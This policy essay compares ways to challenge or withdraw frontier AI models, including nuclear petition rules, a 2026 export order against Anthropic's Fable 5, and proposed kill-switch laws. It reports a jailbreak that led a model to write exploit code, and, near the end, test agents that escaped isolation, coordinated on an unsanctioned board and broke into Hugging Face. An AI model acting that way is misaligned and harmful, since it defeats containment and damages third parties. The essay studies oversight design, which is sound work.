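Section 2.206 of the NRC's regulations lets anyone who thinks a licensed reactor has become unsafe ask the agency to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. Ginsberg (2018), then general counsel of the nuclear industry's trade association, describes the process in *Commission Briefing 10 CFR 2.206 Process*. A petitioner needs some factual basis, but not standing or a particular format. A panel of NRC managers and specialists decides whether to accept the petition, and a senior official then rules on it in writing.

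The NRC's targets allow 90 days to acknowledge or close a petition, another 120 to propose a decision, and 45 more after a comment period ends. These add up to more than eight months, while Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months.

By Ginsberg's count, the NRC completed 412 petitions between 1975 and early 2018. It granted 95 (23%) at least in part, denied 51 but took some action that dealt with the problem, and denied the other 266 outright. Ginsberg considers this a reasonable record because the NRC's staff have often already found the same problem, and she argues that the number of formal orders is a poor measure of success.

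By that measure the record is bad. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's 10 CFR 2.206 Petition Review Process* (2017) found that the agency issued no orders in response to the 38 petitions filed in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. In the auditors' sample of four cases, two proposed decisions were late, by 23 and 56 days. Some petitioners complained that the staff reviewing their petitions had made the decisions they were challenging.

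A petitioner whose request is denied has little recourse. In 2021 a federal appeals court dismissed a challenge to the NRC's refusal to suspend work at the closed San Onofre nuclear plant. *Public Watchdogs v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, available on FindLaw, treats the refusal as a decision not to enforce the law, which courts presume they cannot review.

A petition lets a motivated opponent raise a complaint, and the agency answers with written reasons. But the petitioner cannot obtain the company's documents or have its engineers questioned, and the agency rules on complaints about its own supervision. If an AI law gave outsiders only a right to petition, they would depend on a regulator that had already allowed the release. They would also need a right to a ruling from an independent board, and a right to appeal if the regulator refused to act.

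### The order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw a frontier model three days after releasing it. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no earlier government action had cut off the public's access to a model.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic disables them worldwide |
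| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the department's letter |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask for the evidence |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department allows some organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the remaining controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs an export licence. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of computer chips to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the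 restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cites a copy seen by Bloomberg.

The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans. It received the letter at 5:21 pm and disabled both models within hours.

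#### The evidence

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as told by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the technique had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities.

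Anthropic then ran its own tests and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

These results make the Amazon examples look fairly harmless, if Anthropic described them accurately. They are weaker evidence on whether someone could have extended the technique to more dangerous tasks. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. But the Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous for the public without safeguards, so an easy way around them would be serious.

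The government has not published its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified an emergency order. An opposing lawyer would have asked CAISI what it had advised on 12 June.

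#### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It offered to help write a common industry standard.

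The department loosened the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick wrote that he could change the list "at any time". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", or the risk of the models reaching hostile users.

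The new filter had a cost. Anthropic acknowledged that it blocked more harmless coding requests, and some users complained that Fable had become worse.

### The Fable order compared with a hearing

The order was much faster than any hearing could be. It came three days after release and took effect the same evening, but it left users without Fable 5 for about 19 of the 84 days before Anthropic released Fable 5.1.

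As a substitute for a hearing, the process did badly on all four functions. Amazon, an outside party, found the fault, but it passed on its findings privately and never had to defend them against Anthropic's tests. Nobody else had a right to argue for keeping the model offline. The only outsider to reach a court opposed the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a judge to cancel it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

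The government did not have to disclose its evidence, and the public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained it. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions. They asked for the technical tests behind the order, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. A board would have asked much the same questions, but the members could only request answers.

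No expert for either side answered questions under oath before a judge. Kessler appeared in Congress in July, after the order had ended. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it and said the rules did not require them to.

The process also lacked a neutral decision-maker. Lutnick imposed the controls, judged whether Anthropic had done enough and kept the power to act again. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk, and Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export controls. A decision by an independent board would have been easier to trust, although none of this proves that politics motivated the order.

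The supply chain case shows that court review can add scrutiny of the government's evidence, even when it comes late. The government had to submit its evidence for the designation to a judge, who wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), "The record is slim." Nobody had the chance to assess the evidence against Fable in the same way.

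The order's legal basis was uncertain too. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to the whole world. He also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three published opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain", while Rozenshtein finds it at least plausible. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left the judge little reason to settle the question.

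A hearing might also have produced a narrower order. A better filter eventually solved the problem, and most of Fable's users were not asking about software vulnerabilities. A board could have told Anthropic to block all security work until the new filter was ready and kept the model available for everything else.

The episode has affected later releases. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the administration's voluntary process for new models. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next models to a small group of partners first. The power to withdraw a model after release can make a voluntary access window nearly compulsory, without a hearing at either stage.

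### Putting a court into the process

Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that regulators should ensure that unsafe releases are "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. The policy framework Anthropic published in June sets out several ways to do this.

Under one option, a government agency could act only if it found one of four violations:

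- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to sue for these remedies. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could act before suing, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Alternatively, the law could fast-track the lawsuit. Developers could also get expedited review of any penalty.

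The list of violations would not cover the Amazon report, because Amazon was not Fable's official evaluator and, as an investor in Anthropic, could not have been. An agency would have had to wait for the evaluator or Anthropic to revise its findings. This is a serious gap, which a law could close by adding credible new evidence from any source as a fifth ground.

Anthropic does not say how long a provisional order should last. In American federal courts, a temporary restraining order issued without notice to the other side expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under that limit, the Fable order would have expired on 26 June unless a judge had upheld it.

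Anthropic's later draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would make it harder to block a model. The government would first have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The word "imminent" could exclude slow dangers, such as a model that subtly corrupts safety research over several months. It would probably also have excluded the Fable jailbreak, at least on Anthropic's account of it. Like the Senate negotiators' plan, the draft would give the company access to a judge but would not give outsiders a way to start a case.

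A July House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would favour speed. It would require developers of the most powerful models to build in a "kill switch". The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or other limits in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. A company that kept its model running for two weeks while it fought the order could owe up to $280 million. The department's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

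In November, Representative Greg Casar named a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would target a developer's internal research, so the government would not have to wait for a release to act. The government would still need a way to decide whether a particular project fell under the ban.

| Route | Who can start it | Time needed to stop a model | Burden of proof |
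|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter | Commerce Department | Hours | None before the order, and the company has to sue |
| Anthropic's June option: lawsuit | Government agency | Until a court rules | Agency proves a listed violation |
| Anthropic's June option: provisional order | Government agency | Hours or days | Government persuades a court before the order lapses |
| Anthropic's October draft | Government | Until a court rules | Government proves an imminent catastrophic risk |
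| Kill-switch bill | Homeland Security | Hours or days | Department decides that there is an emergency |
| Petition modelled on 2.206 | Anyone | More than eight months | Petitioner offers some facts, and the regulator decides |

A provisional order with an expiry date is the best of these for emergencies, because the government can act the same day but has to defend its decision soon afterwards. American aviation law has a similar procedure. When the FAA suspends an airline's certificate in an emergency, the suspension takes effect immediately. The airline has two days to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether the emergency is real. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60 days.

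An AI version could add an intervenor. The government would publish its reasons with the order and, within a day or two, give its evidence to the developer and vetted opponents. A board would question both sides' experts in the second week and rule by day 14. Outsiders should also be able to ask the board for an order when the government does nothing, since an administration may have political reasons to leave a favoured company alone.

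The board would need a standard for judging a jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Developers should not decide the final scale, but using it, an intervenor and a company could at least argue about the same four points.

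A full withdrawal should also require stronger evidence than a temporary restriction. The NRC's test for a stay, which usually requires proof of certain and irreparable harm, would be too strict a standard for switching on an extra filter.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In the United States, ordinary lawsuits already provide an adversarial procedure for harm that has happened. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable.

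A lawsuit can perform all four functions, in some respects better than a nuclear hearing. California has a motive to find fault and the money to hire experts. It can demand internal documents and question OpenAI's employees under oath before trial, which intervenors at the NRC ordinarily cannot do. Its lawyers can then cross-examine witnesses directly, and an independent judge decides the legal questions.

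But the case began four months after the break-in, and civil cases that reach trial often take years. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, two models for security work, before California filed. The company could also settle, and the public might then never see the evidence or a judgment. A ruling on what OpenAI did wrong in July 2026 would not necessarily establish whether its current models are safe. A judge could order changes sooner through an injunction, but the state would have to show why they could not wait.

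The prospect of lawsuits should still encourage developers to take more care, but it works best for harm they can afford to pay for. If a disaster would bankrupt a company many times over, the company has little financial reason to care whether it becomes even larger.

### Harm that comes too early to stop

An order to withdraw a model works only if the developer still controls it. Anthropic could disable Fable because customers used it on servers run by the company or its partners. Kimi K2.7, which found the same vulnerabilities as Fable in Anthropic's tests, belongs to a series whose developer has published weights for anyone to use. No order could disable the copies that people have already downloaded.

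Even a hosted model can cause lasting harm before anyone withdraws it. The public had access to Fable for three days, which is long enough to find a vulnerability and write an attack that works without the model. A rival can also send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the answers, a technique called distillation. The rival keeps those answers after the original model goes offline.

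In the Hugging Face break-in, the harm came before release. OpenAI was prompting its models to carry out complex cyberattacks in an internal evaluation of their abilities. Agents using a GPT model and another that OpenAI had not yet released escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

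A hearing triggered by release would not have helped here, whether it came before or after the release. A hearing on OpenAI's safety framework could have covered the isolation of test systems, and intervenors could have asked how the company knew the isolation worked. The kill-switch bill might also help if the cybersecurity agency wrote rules that covered models in testing, but the department would have had to learn of the attack while it was happening.

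### Risks that can wait for review

Review after release is enough when the developer can still fix or withdraw the model and the harm builds up slowly enough for someone to notice. Many common complaints about hosted models meet both conditions, including bad advice, privacy mistakes, flattery and filters that block harmless work. Users may suffer real losses, but a court can compensate them and the developer can correct the model for everyone else. A hearing before every release would delay many safe models to prevent harm that regulators could limit in other ways.

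Narrow jailbreaks also belong in this group if other available models can do what the jailbreaks unlock. The developer should fix them by a deadline, and a board can hear any dispute about their severity while the model stays in use.

Review after release is not enough when a model could give detailed help with biological weapons, because one successful user could kill many people and the instructions would survive the model's withdrawal. It is also not enough when a developer publishes a model's weights, whatever the risk, because a withdrawal order cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. In both cases, opponents need a chance to challenge the model before release.

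Hosted models with strong hacking abilities are the hardest to assign to review before or after release. Defenders benefit from getting them early, and the developer can monitor their use, but a single attack on a hospital or power grid could do damage that no later ruling would repair. A model with a large increase in hacking ability should therefore face a time-limited challenge before general release, with selected defenders allowed to use it during the challenge. Models with smaller increases could be released immediately, as long as a regulator can suspend access within hours and has to justify the suspension to a board within two weeks.
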